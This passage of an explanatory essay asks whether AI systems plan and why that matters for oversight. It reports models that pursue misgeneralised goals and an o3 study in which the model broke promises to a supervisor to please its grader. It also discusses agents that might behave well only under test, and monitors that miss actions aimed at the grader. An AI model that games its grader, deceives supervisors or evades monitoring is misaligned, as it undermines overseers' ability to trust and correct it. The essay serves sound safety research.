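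Planners are still predictable in some ways. Anyone who knows that a chess engine plays to win can predict that it will take a free queen in a position nobody has seen before. Knowing a planner's goal can be a better guide to new situations than a long record of its behaviour. But that record often fits several goals, so it may not show which one the planner has.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, connects planning to loss of control. The systems Carlsmith worries about have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. AlphaZero plans in this sense, but its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent the advantages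 of gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown. Finding that a system plans therefore matters much more if it also understands its situation and has access to email, code and money.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year later. Carlsmith calls the first estimate "highly-unstable" and lists confusion about concepts such as planning among the most likely ways the argument could be misleading.

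### Wrong goals without planning

The first experiments to show trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal gave no evidence that the agents were planning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

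This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. More varied training made it much rarer, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

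Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, although the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. An agent that chose its moves by comparing those estimates would have stayed there, so its behaviour looks more like a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without learned optimisation, which their experiments don't demonstrate.

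One formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed compares how probable a path through a grid is if the system is an agent heading for some square with how probable it is if the system is a "device" following an arbitrary policy. One policy kept going to the place where the goal used to be, and its path was several million times more probable under the agent explanation. Another policy had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere, and the test gave it only a 7% probability of being an agent.

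This test separates competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, but it can't detect planning. It uses only the path, so a system that had stored which direction to move from each square to reach the goal would also pass as an agent.

The CoinRun result weakens the claim that planning makes a wrong goal dangerous. A system acting from habit can also pursue a wrong goal in new situations, as long as they resemble the old ones closely enough for the habit to work. Planning matters because it lets the system cope with less familiar situations, and with people who try to stop it in ways it hasn't encountered before.

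### What chess leaves out

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a system can plan, whether it is planning in a particular case, and what goal it is planning towards. Chess research helps with the first two but is little help with the third.

| Question | Evidence from chess | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system plan? | Play with more or less search, and interventions on internal activity | Whether it can plan in other tasks |
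| Is it planning in this case? | Positions where the familiar move and the calculated move differ | Ordinary positions, where both lead to the same move |
| What is its goal? | Very little, because the rules fix the goal | What it pursues when its training goal and its developers' intentions conflict |

Chess is a convenient test of planning because its goal is fixed. Both sides are trying to win, so a researcher can treat a missed checkmate as a mistake and look for its cause. Outside games, an odd action may be a planning failure or a successful step towards some other goal. A developer who assumes it is a planning failure would try to make the system more capable, which is the wrong remedy if the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

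Even in chess, a network's training target can differ slightly from the aim of the game. In the training data that Ruoss and colleagues used, for example, a quicker checkmate scored no higher than a slower one.

### Measuring what a model is aiming for

Some recent work tries to measure goals directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, then checks how fully the model uses them on a larger task. This separates ability from willingness to use it and shows how strongly a model pursues a goal it was given, but it isn't designed to find a goal that nobody intended. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests, using altered environments and several goals, with probes of the model's internal activity.

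*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tests for one unintended goal, reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, for example during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

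To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how models behave, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

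The models were an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As in the devaluation experiments on rats, the researchers changed what an outcome was worth and watched whether behaviour changed. By that standard, the late version was acting towards a goal, and that goal was largely the grader's approval.

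The result doesn't show that the model planned, because it could have recalled the grader's preference and followed it without working through any consequences. In other tests, where the choice was as small as single or double quotation marks, the model's sensitivity to the grader still increased on average over the training run. The study provides a good deal of evidence about the model's goal but little about planning, while chess research does roughly the reverse.

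Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It generally identified the right authority, except that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a lean towards the grader in a single model hard to interpret. The increase between the early and late versions is better evidence, though it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

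### Should regulators single out planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose banning the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They argue that safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained that an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until its release. Tricking agents into believing that a test is the real world might work for years and then fail on the first agent able to detect the trick.

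The definition covers algorithms designed to produce plans and to favor those predicted to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term rewards. A regulator could therefore apply the rule by looking at how developers build a system, with training computation as a rough proxy for its capability, and would not need to find a plan inside a network. However, the category may not match what systems have learned. The rule could cover a system that relies on habits and miss one that learned to plan through some other kind of training.

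Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because their actions would be about as competent as a person's. This is reasonable for a faithful imitator, but it wouldn't justify exempting a network that imitates a powerful search program. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network that learns to model human reasoning might reuse the same machinery to do its own optimisation.

Cohen accepts that the rule would also stop some harmless systems. The loss could be large, because planning is much of what makes AI useful. Carlsmith argues that running a business or an experiment, or achieving a political goal, usually means choosing actions by their expected results, especially in new settings with little room for trial and error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Cohen's co-author Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI"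 that isn't an agent. But separating useful AI from planning may not be simple, because, as Carlsmith argues, even a system that only answers questions may benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that AI needs an ability for a task because people use that ability for it. Such predictions have often been wrong. For example, AI can play strong chess without a search program. Some work that seems to require planners may not need them.

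### Planning by the whole system

A network that can't plan may still be part of a system that does. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several programs that can plan only in combination. One suggests plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. AlphaZero similarly divides the work between a network and a search program.

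Tools can do this for language models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more of Pricope's chess puzzles when it could run code. Written reasoning can also hold intermediate steps that wouldn't fit into a single pass through the network. Evidence that a network doesn't plan internally is little reassurance when a product gives the network a code interpreter and hours to work, so any assessment of planning has to cover the whole system that people will use.

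### The cost of each mistake

If developers mistake a planner for a pattern matcher, they will expect it to become incompetent when conditions change. They may rely on that as a safeguard and check only for the harmful actions they have already thought of. In the supplies example, they would test whether the agent asks for approval but not look for split orders. They may also try to remove bad behaviour by training against each instance. Højmark and colleagues warn that this could only teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders check.

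The opposite mistake is to take a pattern matcher for a planner. Users will then expect it to adapt when conditions change. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting rarely made illegal moves in familiar chess positions but made them in most random ones, so anyone who had inferred a general ability to plan from the familiar positions would have been wrong. In medicine or driving, this misplaced trust could kill people even if the system had no wrong goal. The mistake can also lead investigators to look for a hidden motive when the system misread its input, and lead regulators to ban something useful.

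For a highly capable agent with wide access, overlooking a plan is probably the worse mistake, because the damage may be impossible to undo. For a weaker system that people depend on in unusual conditions, the more likely problem is overestimating its ability to adapt. When the evidence is unclear, developers can guard against both mistakes by setting the system's access as if it plans and relying on it only for what it could do without planning.

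### What a diagnosis would change

Before release, evaluators who think a system relies on patterns should test it in as many different situations as they can. The CoinRun results suggest that even a little of the right variety in training helps a lot. For a system that plans, evaluators also need to vary what it stands to gain and which routes are open to it, and to look for routes they hadn't expected. Simply telling a model that its grader and its users disagree may not work. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

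Whether an AI plans also affects how far to trust its good test results. If it relies on pattern recognition, confidence in it should fall as situations become less like those in training and testing. If it plans, it may stay competent in much less familiar situations, so confidence depends more on knowing its goal. A thousand more tests would show almost nothing about that goal if the intended goal and a plausible wrong one lead to the same action in all of them. A few tests in which the two goals lead to different actions could be very informative, but only if the system doesn't recognise them as tests.

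If a model has to work out its plan in text, a monitor that reads the text has a chance to stop a harmful action before the model takes it. A developer would then have good reason to keep that text readable and to avoid training methods that move the planning inside the network. But a written trace can leave out what drove the answer, so if the model can plan without writing, a harmless trace is weak evidence that it has no harmful plan. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least some transcripts, a monitor looking for such reasoning would have found nothing to flag. Developers of a model like this would also need to monitor its actions and internal activity, and to limit what it can do without approval.
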